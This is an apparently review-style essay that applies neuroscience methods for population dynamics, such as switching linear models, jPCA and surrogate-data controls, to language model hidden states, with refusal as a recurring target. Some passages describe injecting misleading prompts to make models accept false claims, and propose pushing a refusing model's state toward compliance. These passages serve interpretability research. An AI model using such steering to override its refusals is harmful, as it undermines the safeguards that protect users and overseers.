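*Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* (Kao, Ryu and Shenoy, 2017) tested a linear rule in decoders that let two monkeys control a cursor through electrodes in their motor cortex. Such electrodes gradually lose their signals, which the experiment simulated by ignoring 110 of 192 electrodes in one monkey and 60 of 96 in the other. One decoder learned a new rule from the remaining electrodes. Another kept a rule from recordings more than two years old and learned only how the remaining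 electrodes related to it. The monkeys hit 19.4 and 13.9 targets a minute with the old rule, and 6.0 and 8.0 with the new one.

This is good evidence that the rule captured something lasting about the cortex. But the advantage may not carry over to language models, because the rule helped by compensating for neurons that were not recorded.

### A fixed readout with a changing rule

Dynamics and a fixed direction can also work together, as Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) found in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed monkeys a cloud of moving red and green dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to report either which way the dots were moving or which colour was more common. Both motion and colour affected the prefrontal population in both contexts, so the irrelevant information was not blocked before it got there. The monkey's choice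 could be read from the population's activity along much the same direction in each context.

To find out how the right information might be selected, the researchers trained an artificial recurrent network on the task and analysed its rule. A simplified version needs three numbers, for choice ($c$), motion ($m$) and colour ($k$):

$$\text{motion context: } c \leftarrow c + m \qquad\qquad \text{colour context: } c \leftarrow c + k$$

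Suppose the dots move right ($m = 1$) and are mostly green ($k = -1$). From the state (0, 1, −1), the choice rises to 1 in the motion context and falls to −1 in the colour context. The readout is the first number in both contexts, and only the rule differs. The trained network had the same weights in both contexts, but each context's cue moved it into a different region of its state space, where a different linear rule described its behaviour.

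The network reproduced the main patterns in the recordings, so this mechanism is plausible for the monkeys but not proven. Refusal could work similarly. One direction might represent the decision to refuse in every conversation, while mentioning a weapon raises the score along that direction in a request for instructions but not in a history lesson. A probe would be accurate in both conversations but would not explain why the mention has an effect in only one.

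### Switching between linear rules

A single linear rule with a stable resting point always returns to that point, so it cannot describe a system that settles into either of two outcomes. A switching linear model has several regimes, each with its own linear rule. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write the standard version as

$$P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = T_{ij}, \qquad x_{t+1} = A_{z_{t+1}} x_t + b_{z_{t+1}} + \varepsilon_t$$

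where $z_t$ is the number of the current regime and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from one regime to another. If regime $k$ is stable and lasts long enough, the state approaches $(I - A_k)^{-1} b_k$. For example, one regime could follow $0.8s + 0.2$ and settle at 1, while another follows $0.8s$ and settles at 0. A push fades within either regime, but a switch sends the score to a different resting point, which would suit reasoning traces with a decisive opening sentence.

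In the standard version, the chance of a switch depends on the current regime but not on the state $x$. Linderman and colleagues therefore added a recurrent version, in which it depends on both. They tried both versions on a simulated car that goes round an oval track and changes its rule at particular places. The standard model switched at random moments, and the paths it generated did not look like ovals. The recurrent model learned where to switch and reproduced the laps. Expressing a claim such as "the model starts refusing once the harm score passes a threshold" requires the recurrent version.

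### Rules from layer to layer

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, fitted a rule along the layer axis. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens and ran them through GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. For each passage they recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. They then found the main directions of variation in the whole cloud of states at each layer. Their rule turns and stretches the cloud at layer $t$ to match the cloud $\tau$ layers later:

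$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top} x(t) + w(t,\tau)$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the main directions at layer $t$, $\Lambda$ contains the amount of stretching along each, and $w$ is a random error.

The predicted and real clouds looked alike, and a linear classifier could not separate them. However, the rule takes its rotation and stretching from the two clouds, so the predicted cloud has the right spread in every direction by construction. The errors for individual passages are more informative. In the formula Sarfati and colleagues fitted to them, the variance of the error grows by about 20 per cent per layer and depends only on the layer being predicted, so a forecast of layer 20 would be no better from layer 19 than from layer 12. The rule seems to describe the cloud much better than it describes individual passages.

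The researchers suggest that a text's meaning lies in how its path departs from the average path. If so, the difference between a prompt the model refuses and one it answers would be in the term that the rule treats as noise.

The common path comes from training. When the weights were reset to random values, the hidden states moved in nearly parallel straight lines and the error formula failed. The rule also worked in four larger models, except at the last layer in three of them. The study gives some guidance on how far to shorten hidden states. Keeping 256 of GPT-2's 1,024 dimensions at each layer preserved most of its next-token predictions, but the 256 dimensions were not the same at every layer.

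Fernando and Guitchounts looked for rotations in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before each of the 64 attention and feed-forward steps and plotted every entry's value against its rate of change. The average entry made 10.7 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Each of these rotations involves a single entry, whereas the rotations in jPCA involve different dimensions of the population. A value rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while it is negative, so any entry that goes up and down will tend to circle in such a plot. The result shows that entries fluctuate in an orderly way, but it doesn't identify a rule they share.

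Their second experiment comes closer to testing one. While the model processed the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they moved its hidden state to various points in the plane of the first two principal components. The state tended to return towards its original path after a move in the middle layers, but often ended up far away after a move at the first layer or near the last. The return resembles the recovery in the scalar example, but the researchers did not fit a rule that predicts its speed. Although the sentence is a refusal by a fictional computer, the experiment did not measure refusal.

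Jaca and colleagues found that small disturbances grew over the first few layers, stayed large through the middle of the network and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original disturbance. A linear rule may therefore work well for small disturbances even if it fails for large ones.

### Rules from sentence to sentence

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching model to written reasoning. They collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models answering questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. After removing steps with very little movement, they had about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They used the final layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence and kept 40 principal components, which contained about half the variance.

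A single linear rule had an $R^2$ of 0.51. Its errors fell into several clusters, as they might if the rule were averaging over different kinds of step, and four clusters fitted them well. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore used four regimes:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\big(M_{z_t} V^{\top} h_t + b_{z_t}\big) + \varepsilon_t$$

The columns of $V$ are the 40 directions, and each regime has its own matrix $M$ and constant $b$. On new trajectories the $R^2$ rose to 0.68. They also removed parts of the model one at a time:

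| Version | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant | 0.35 |

The first row should match the 0.68 but doesn't, and Carson and Reisizadeh give no reason for the difference. Comparing 0.74 with 0.58 is fairest because only the number of regimes changes. The last row is close to a prediction of no change, so slow movement alone does not explain the good fit.

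Some of the gain from switching may come from hindsight. The prediction depends on the probability that the model is in each regime. The researchers define this probability using only the states so far, but they calculate it with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally uses later states as well. Even with pure random noise, which can't be predicted, choosing the better of two constant predictions after seeing the answer gives an $R^2$ of 0.64.

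The rule also transferred better between tasks than between models. A rule fitted to Llama 2 70B's answers to arithmetic problems had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on similar answers, 0.65 on the same model's answers to questions that need several facts, and only 0.48 on Mistral 7B's answers to arithmetic problems.

### A model of accepting misinformation

The closest these methods have come to refusal is a second study by the same researchers, in which a language model either rejects a false claim or comes to accept it. They slipped misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B, on subjects such as public health and conspiracy theories. There were about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences. At each sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true and computed a belief score,

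$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

In most trajectories, the belief score either stayed near 0 or rose sharply to near 1. The dynamical model had three regimes, one for rejecting the claim, one for accepting it and one for the transition between them. The misleading prompts made a switch to the accepting regime much more likely, and the fitted rule for that regime moved the state towards high belief scores.

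The table shows how well three methods predicted the next hidden state, and whether the model would accept the claim at the end.

| Method | $R^2$, Llama 2 70B | Final belief, Llama 2 70B | $R^2$, Gemma 7B | Final belief, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear rule | 0.35 | 55% | 0.33 | 52% |
| Recurrent network | 0.48 | 68% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Switching model | 0.72 | 88% | 0.69 | 85% |

The text gives higher figures for the simpler methods, up to 78 per cent for the final belief, so the switching model's lead may be smaller than it looks here. The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, the current belief score or a probe for it. If most trajectories stay near 0 or 1 once there, the current score may already predict the outcome very well. The switching model would then be useful mainly for trajectories that have not yet settled near either value.

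### Reasoning models and their base models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used switching models to study what changes when developers train a language model to reason. They compared four reasoning models with their base models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of general knowledge questions. As before, each step was a sentence.

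To shorten the hidden states, they adapted CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a small network to place related moments close together. For the sentence at step $t$, with shortened state $z_t$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_t^{\top} z_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(z_t^{\top} z_{+}/\tau) + \sum_{-} \exp(z_t^{\top} z_{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $z_+$ is the state for a neighbouring sentence, each $z_-$ is the state for a distant sentence or one from another problem, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the method distinguishes them. The result is small when the states of neighbouring sentences are close together and the other states are far away.

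The table lists each model's effective number of regimes, which gives rare regimes less weight, and the share of steps on which the regime stays the same.

| Pair | Regimes, base | Regimes, reasoning | Staying, base | Staying, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

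So the title's "persistent" states are clear in only two of the four pairs, and the other two differ mainly in the number of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues consider a third measure the most consistent evidence. It is the distance between the fitted switching probabilities and purely random switching, and it rose in all four pairs. But if staying put is the only transition more likely than chance, this distance is simply

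$$p - \frac{1}{K}$$

where $p$ is the chance of staying and $K$ is the number of regimes. Putting the table's figures into this formula reproduces all eight published averages to within 0.02, so the third measure adds almost nothing to the other two.

The number of regimes is hard to interpret. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with more regimes than necessary can split one into identical copies. Its predictions stay the same, but it appears to switch between regimes more often. Before naming regimes, an experimenter should check that their rules differ.

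### How much the switching explains

For three of the pairs, Harrasse and colleagues report how much switching improves the $R^2$ over a single linear rule on two sets of mathematics problems. The gain was 0.062 to 0.116 in the base models and 0.035 to 0.064 in the reasoning models, and it was larger in the base model in all six comparisons. Reasoning training may have produced more regimes, but switching between them improved the predictions less. The switching models also left much of the variation unexplained, with an $R^2$ on the mathematics problems of 0.45 to 0.65 in base models and 0.24 to 0.48 in reasoning models.

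CEBRA pulls neighbouring sentences together, which could make regimes look persistent, so the researchers retrained it with related pairs drawn at random from within the same solution. The reasoning model still stayed in its regimes longer in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning models might also look different only because they get more answers right, so the researchers compared the two Qwen 14B models on arithmetic problems that both solved. An average regime lasted 8.7 sentences in the reasoning model and 2.9 in the base model.

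They then shuffled the order of the sentences before fitting. Regimes became shorter, and the gain over a linear rule became negative in every case, between −0.05 and −0.44. The method assigns regimes using the whole sequence, but a strong advantage from this hindsight should have survived the shuffling. This suggests that hindsight was not the main source of the original gain. Shuffling also destroys any gradual drift, however, so the test shows that order matters but not that the model switches between regimes.

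In the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but swapped their labels, applying one regime's rule to sentences in another. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers, so the regimes' rules must differ in ways that affect the fit. The test changes only the fitted model and leaves the language model's hidden states and answers unchanged, although the paper calls it a causal test.

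The regimes partly match the sentences' roles, such as planning or checking, as labelled by another language model. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work. A reader could often identify such sentences from the text alone, so it is unclear whether the hidden states predict the next step any better than the words do. Neither this model nor Carson and Reisizadeh's has an input term for the words.

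### Steering and pruning with the fitted rule

Harrasse and colleagues also used a reasoning model's fitted rule to steer its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime nearest to the base model's current state and looked up the most likely next regime. They then pushed the hidden state towards where that next regime's rule would take it. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, two base models solved between 22 and 60 per cent of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

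The baseline for these figures is zero only because the problems were chosen from those the base model had failed. A problem that a model solves one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of eight failures in a row, and a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts. Some of the improvement would therefore have appeared without steering. Eight new attempts with no push, and eight with a random push of the same size, would show how much. It is also unclear how much the switching between regimes matters here. The most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most pushes would have pushed the model towards the regime it was already in.

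The pruning experiment compares its method, PrefixGuard, with a proper baseline, which is to take the most common answer from several attempts. PrefixGuard starts four solutions, pauses each after a quarter of the token budget and continues only the most promising one. It then adds some fresh attempts and picks a final answer. The score for a partial solution combines several measures, including the time it has spent in regimes that often lead to wrong answers. PrefixGuard was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

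The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of only 21 problems on which the baseline varied widely between runs. Still, 11 improvements out of 12 are unlikely to be luck, and they show that the early hidden states contain useful information about the outcome. To show that the switching rule is what extracts this information, the researchers would need to compare PrefixGuard with a linear probe that predicts correctness from the same partial solutions.

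### Limits on prediction and the case of refusal

Some changes may be too small for any fitted rule to detect in advance. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt, then had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model always choose the most probable next token. In about 90 per cent of cases, the altered and original runs at first produced the same words, and their hidden states could grow more alike. Then one token differed and the runs separated quickly. An exponential curve, which is normally used to describe this kind of separation, fitted poorly because the distance between the runs jumped.

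A forecast of the average path would miss a jump like this, which is another reason to forecast how likely each outcome is. Longer steps may also help, because the separation was more gradual when the researchers compared whole sentences instead of single hidden states.

They also restricted how far back attention could reach. With a medium-length window, the runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the window while the generated words were still identical. With a long window, they separated after a delay. How far ahead a rule can forecast may therefore depend on how much earlier text attention can reach.

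Researchers have fitted these rules to ordinary prose, to solving mathematics and general-knowledge problems, and to accepting false claims. No one seems to have fitted them to refusal during written reasoning. Researchers could adapt the study of false claims by treating refusal and compliance as the two stable regimes and replacing the belief score with the resampled outcome after each sentence. The hardest baseline to beat would be Ri and colleagues' linear probe at the first token of the reasoning.

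## Ruling out misleading trajectories

A smooth curve or a steady rotation suggests that each state leads to the next by a rule, but it can also arise when unconnected units become active one after another, when inputs drive the activity, or when the analysis distorts the data. Neuroscientists have argued about these possibilities since Churchland and colleagues reported rotations in motor cortex, and most of the controls they developed also work for language models.

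### Neurons that fire in sequence

Suppose that one neuron fires as a cosine of time, another fires as a sine, and neither affects the other. Plotting one against the other still gives a circle, and the pair obeys jPCA's rotation-only rule exactly.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, looked for something similar in data from Churchland and colleagues on 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by the time at which their average activity peaked. Activity passed down the sorted list in a wave, in roughly the same order for every kind of reach. They then split the list into early, middle and late neurons and plotted the three groups' average activity against each other. The curves looked much like the published rotations, even though they hadn't used jPCA to produce them.

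They also simulated 218 neurons with no motor properties. Each fired in a single bump, one millisecond after the neuron before it, with a random height for each condition. At first jPCA returned only noise. When this wave of activity started at 50 milliseconds in half the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the other half, jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons peaked together, it returned no circles, even with staggered starts.

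The staggered starts matter because jPCA normally analyses only how the conditions differ from their average. The difference between an early wave and a late one also passes through the neurons in order, so it rotates. The simulation shows that rotations can arise without a rule linking one neuron to another, but it depends on conditions that differ in timing. Prompts can also differ in timing if the harmful word comes early in some and late in others. Aligning the trajectories at that word reduces this problem.

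Lebedev and colleagues conclude that the rotations give little or no insight into how motor cortex works. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since neurons that drive one another could also fire in sequence. They did establish that researchers cannot identify the mechanism behind a rotation from the rotation alone.

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found such waves in several more datasets. In their simplest model, the activity of neuron $j$ at time $t$ is

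$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{t - a - bj}{\sigma}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

where $a$ is the wave's starting time, $b$ is the delay from one neuron to the next and $\sigma$ sets the width of each bump. With $b = 0$ all the neurons peak together and there is no rotation. With a very large $b$ their bumps no longer overlap, and the rotation disappears again. In between, the path for a single condition turns. Whether the paths for many conditions turn the same way depends mostly on how the variation between conditions compares with the variation within each one. A wave is therefore enough to make one path rotate, but it does not by itself explain the shared rotation that Churchland and colleagues had reported.

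### Curves that the projection creates

Researchers usually reduce a trajectory to two or three dimensions to draw it. Kuzmina and colleagues measured how sharply paths turned in the original recordings and again after principal component analysis. The projection often added sharp bends, and some paths turned the opposite way. Measuring curvature before reducing the data avoids these distortions.

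They also mention a "horseshoe artefact", in which correlations between neighbouring times are enough to produce a curved path. A random walk shows how strong this effect can be. Take many steps of equal length in a space with thousands of dimensions, and choose the direction of every step at random. Principal component analysis of that path gives component $k$ a share of the variance close to

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

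so the first two components hold 61 and 15 per cent. The score on the first component follows half a cosine wave from start to finish, and the score on the second follows a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a smooth horseshoe that seems to need only two dimensions. The residual stream is also a running sum, so its path through the layers could look like this even if the updates had nothing to do with one another.

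### Building surrogate data

Researchers test whether a pattern is more than a by-product of simpler features by generating surrogate data, which share those features with the recording but lack the pattern. The result depends on which features the surrogates keep. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, Churchland and colleagues shuffled responses between conditions, but later work found that this shuffle could not distinguish the rotations they reported from trivial ones in simulated neurons tuned to movement.

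Comparing a recording with surrogate data is a weak test if the surrogates barely resemble the recording. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* (2016) examines a component of motor cortex activity that is nearly the same for all movements. In the real data, up to 98 per cent of a component's variance was common to all conditions. In 1,000 rounds of surrogates that matched only each neuron's frequencies, no component exceeded 18 per cent. But those surrogates were essentially filtered noise and did not look like real neural responses, so the researchers added controls that did.

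Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed surrogates that keep much more. Their concern, as *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains it, was that an experimenter can find many specific patterns by chance in data as complex as the firing of many neurons. They treat the recording as a block of numbers $Z_{tkc}$, one for each time $t$, neuron $k$ and condition $c$. After subtracting the means, the covariance between times $i$ and $j$ is

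$$\Sigma^{T}_{ij} = \sum_{k}\sum_{c} Z_{ikc}\,Z_{jkc}$$

which is high for neighbouring times if the activity is smooth. Two similar sums measure how alike the neurons are and how alike the conditions are. The method then draws artificial blocks at random from the least structured distribution that matches the chosen means and covariances on average. An experimenter can match the covariances across times alone, across times and neurons, or across all three, as *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* does for recordings of responses to the end of a sound.

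The experimenter runs the same analysis on every surrogate and counts how many score at least as high as the recording. With 100 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

Suppose one neuron always peaks 50 milliseconds after another. The surrogates keep the smoothness of the activity and the overall similarity of the two neurons, but not the fixed delay. If a rotation is stronger in the real data than in the surrogates, it is therefore more than a by-product of smooth, correlated activity. The rotations in motor cortex passed this test, as Kuzmina and colleagues acknowledge. But a travelling wave consists of fixed delays and would probably pass too, so the test doesn't show what produces the rotations.

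### Rotations in networks driven by feedback

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) tested whether rotations need connections within the population. They trained an artificial network to bring a simulated arm back into place after a push. The network received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. In a second version, they removed the connections between neurons in the same layer, so that any change in activity had to come from the sensory signals. They also recorded from monkeys doing a similar task.

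The table shows how well two rules fitted each set of activity: jPCA's rotation-only rule and a linear rule with no restrictions.

| Source of activity | $R^2$, rotation only | $R^2$, any linear rule | Beat the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with internal connections | 0.55 | 0.83 | Both rules |
| Network without internal connections | 0.43 | 0.54 | Rotation only |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 | 0.50 | Both rules |
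| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.56 | Both rules |
| Simulated muscles | 0.02 | 0.31 | Not tested |

So a population with no internal connections can still rotate and beat the surrogates. The unrestricted rule separates the two networks better. Motor cortex passed that test, but so did the somatosensory and parietal areas, which process signals from the body. A weak pattern can also beat the surrogates. When the intact network followed a target moving at constant speed, the rotation-only rule beat them with an $R^2$ of only 0.13.

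In the intact network, a linear readout of the sensory signals reproduced the rotating activity with an $R^2$ of 0.99. This does not show that feedback alone causes the rotations, because the network moves the arm, which in turn produces the feedback. Kalidindi and colleagues suggest that the rotations may reflect the whole motor system. A language model is in a similar loop, since the text it writes becomes part of its input.

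*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compares motor cortex with visual cortex and gives separate evidence that motor cortex does more than follow its inputs. If neurons respond to a few outside variables, recordings from a few neurons are enough to reconstruct the rest. If the population follows a linear rule, recordings from a few conditions are enough to reconstruct the rest, because a starting state that mixes two others leads to the same mixture of their paths. All the visual recordings were simplest across neurons, while all the motor recordings were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

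### Changing the activity directly

Neuroscientists have also tried to force activity off its usual path. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The paper lists three signs of an attractor: states stay within a small part of the space, return to it after a disturbance, and remain there without outside help. Inputs may be present but must not change over time or favour one of the candidate states. A reasoning trace rarely meets that condition, because every new word is a different input.

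Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, challenged monkeys to change their neural trajectories. The monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity, which gave them real-time feedback on it (University of Pittsburgh, *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway*, 2025). The task required them to move the cursor along some paths that followed the natural sequence of activity and others that went backwards or sideways. Even after extended practice, they could hardly depart from the natural sequence. According to Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, visual guidance and rewards did not help.

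The monkeys had a reason to produce a different sequence of neural activity and failed, which a record of responses to a stimulus could not have shown. The researchers attribute the failure to the underlying circuitry. They tested the monkeys over one to two hours, so longer training might still change the sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, compares the limit to a tennis player whose serve stops improving despite hours of practice.

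A trajectory can pass through states in a fixed order without fixed timing. Yin and Andersen (2025) studied brain-controlled cursor movements that lasted from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Movements in the same direction began from the same neural state whatever their duration, but during long ones the activity in motor cortex effectively paused until the cursor reached its goal. A rule fitted only to short movements would miss this pause. Language models' reasoning traces also vary greatly in length, so a rule fitted to short traces needs testing on long ones.

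Fernando and Guitchounts cite Inagaki and colleagues (2019) as evidence that some states before a movement are attractors. Inagaki and colleagues used light to briefly disturb activity in the frontal cortex of mice that were waiting to make one of two movements. The activity usually returned towards the end point it had been approaching, but occasionally it moved to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. This pattern would be expected if the activity had two resting points with a boundary between them.

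### Checks for language models

The table lists five ways in which a language model can produce a misleading trajectory, with a control for each.

| Possible cause | Control | Result against a dynamical claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer adds to a running sum | Swap updates between prompts at every layer, then add them up again | The rule fits the swapped paths as well as the real ones | Proposed |
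| Hidden states grow with depth | Rescale every state to length 1 before the analysis | The acceleration or divergence disappears | Proposed |
| New tokens act as inputs | Predict the next state from the new words alone | Adding the present state does not improve the prediction | Proposed |
| A time-aware embedding groups neighbouring steps | Retrain it on related pairs drawn at random | The smooth path or the lasting regimes disappear | Run by Harrasse and colleagues, whose main difference in regimes remained |
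| Any disturbance fades | Push equally far in random directions | Random pushes fade in the same way | Proposed for refusal |

**Running sums.** Fernando and Guitchounts found that the entries of the residual stream correlated above 0.8 between neighbouring layers, even near the start, and that the correlation rose with depth. Adding up unrelated updates would give a similar result. After $l$ updates of equal length in random directions, the cosine similarity between one state and the next is

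$$\sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

or 0.89 after four updates and 0.97 after 16.

The control for rotations shuffles the layers, which keeps the values of each entry but destroys the smoothness of its path, so it shows only that the original path was smooth. A stricter control swaps updates between prompts. Each prompt keeps its own starting state but receives, at every layer, the update that the model computed for some other prompt. The new path is still a running sum, with the same average course and updates of realistic size. It lacks only the dependence of each update on the prompt's current state, which a dynamical rule is supposed to describe.

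A trajectory that passes these checks may still not reveal what the model computes. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that motion from layer to layer is not enough to identify the computation, so it also uses the states at selected layers.

**Growing states.** Fernando and Guitchounts also found that activations grew with depth and that the state moved faster, most of all in the last third of the network. If every hidden state grew by 10 per cent per layer without changing direction, its speed would also rise by 10 per cent per layer, and the distance between two prompts' states would become about 17 times as large over 30 layers. A linear rule would fit perfectly, and someone studying refusal might report that refused and answered prompts diverge. Rescaling the states to length 1 would remove all of this movement.

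Rescaling discards length, which might carry information, so it is best to report both the rescaled and the original trajectories. Normalisation keeps trajectories within bounds, as Jaca and colleagues point out, so a path that stays in a limited region is not by itself evidence of an attractor.

**New tokens.** *ControlJEPA* (2026) treats the final layer's next hidden state as a function of its current state and the new token. As with persona drift, the test is whether adding the current state to the input improves the prediction. If the new token alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.60 on held-out texts and the two together give 0.62, the state adds only 0.02, even if a rule based on the state alone predicts well. When each step is a sentence, a vector summarising the new sentence can replace the new token. That vector should come from a separate model that has not read the earlier text, because otherwise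 it will already contain some of the information in the state.

Failing to account for changing tokens can also create apparent dynamics. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models on law, science, code and mathematics. The cosine similarity between one step and the next was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the feed-forward layers push in opposite directions.

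Unrelated states would give almost the same number. If a state happens to lie far to one side, the step into it goes that way and the step out of it usually comes back. When neighbouring states have a correlation of $\rho$ and the correlation fades at a constant rate, the expected similarity is about

$$-\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

which is −0.5 for unrelated states and −0.4 for $\rho = 0.2$. The figure is therefore what we would expect if each token's state had only a little in common with the last. This would also explain why it hardly varied. Shuffling the tokens' states and measuring again would show how far −0.4 is from the value for no order at all.

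The experiment with monkeys suggests another check, which nobody seems to have run: giving the model the same sentences in reverse order. If its path through the hidden states also runs backwards, the sentences determine where the state is. If the path keeps its usual direction, something in the model imposes the order. The sentences need to make sense in either order, as a list of separate facts about a request would, because reversing an argument would change its meaning as well as its sequence.

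Repeated sampling offers a further test. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) examines how activity on single trials departs from the average path for the same condition. In a language model, an experimenter could sample many traces from one prompt, subtract the average state at each step and check whether a deviation at one step predicts the deviation at the next. If it does not, a rule that fitted the original traces was only describing their average path. If it does, the rule still needs to include the new words as inputs, because two traces that deviate in the same way may simply contain text about the same thing.

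Some methods of reducing hidden states to fewer dimensions, such as the CEBRA method that Harrasse and colleagues adapted, learn to place neighbouring steps close together. Hidden states also contain some information about how far a text has progressed, which an embedding can use to produce a smooth path for almost any text. Besides retraining on random pairs, an experimenter can shuffle the steps of every trace, retrain the embedding on the shuffled order and plot the result. If the path is just as smooth, the smoothness must come from the method. Fitting the dynamical rule to the original hidden states, or to a projection that ignores time, also helps, because a rule that works only in the embedding may describe the embedding's training more than the language model.

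A hidden state may recover from a push for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. When Fernando and Guitchounts moved a hidden state within a plane, they rebuilt it from its two coordinates in that plane and the average state. This erased everything else specific to the prompt, so the intervention changed much more than the state's position in the plane. If the other tokens are intact, later layers can also copy lost information back from them through attention.

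Growth in a state's length can also look like recovery. A push of 2 is 20 per cent of a state of length 10 but 5 per cent of a state of length 40, so the disturbed and undisturbed states become more similar in direction even if the gap between them does not shrink. When tracking recovery across tokens, the experimenter has to keep the text the same in both runs, because different words may cause or prevent the recovery. Yang and colleagues did this to separate the effects of steering from those of rewritten reasoning.

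For refusal, a convincing experiment would push the state towards compliance by increasing amounts, partway through a trace that normally ends in refusal. If refusal and compliance are two attractors, small pushes should fade and the model should still refuse, while pushes beyond some threshold should carry the state to where it normally lies when the model complies. Few runs should settle in between. If the probability of refusal instead falls steadily as the push grows, and the state stays where the push left it, a score along a fixed direction describes the result just as well.

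## Steering with corrections that change over time

A constant vector adds the same correction to every hidden state, regardless of how much is needed, if any. This may be one reason constant steering works on average but fails on many individual prompts. Researchers have tried reducing the correction as the text gets longer, setting it from the current hidden state, and calculating it from a model of how each layer changes the state. Much of the improvement so far could come from adjusting the strength alone. Modelling the layers has helped mainly when the steering is strong, and not in every language model.

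| Method | What it measures while the model runs | How it uses a rule for the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | Nothing | Not at all |
| Decaying strength | The number of tokens so far | Not at all |
| In-distribution steering | The present hidden state | Not at all |
| PID steering | Nothing | To justify the choice of vectors |
| Activation-LQR | The score along a direction at each layer | To calculate the push |

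### Strength that decays over tokens

The simplest change is to push hard at the start of the reply and more gently afterwards. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, multiplies the steering vector by

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens the model has already written. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth.

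Xie tested this on arithmetic word problems in two Gemma 2 models, using a sparse autoencoder feature associated with mathematical reasoning. A strong constant push made the smaller model write "Since" over and over, but the decaying push did not. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| Set-up | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
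|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying push | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One extra word in the prompt, no steering | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

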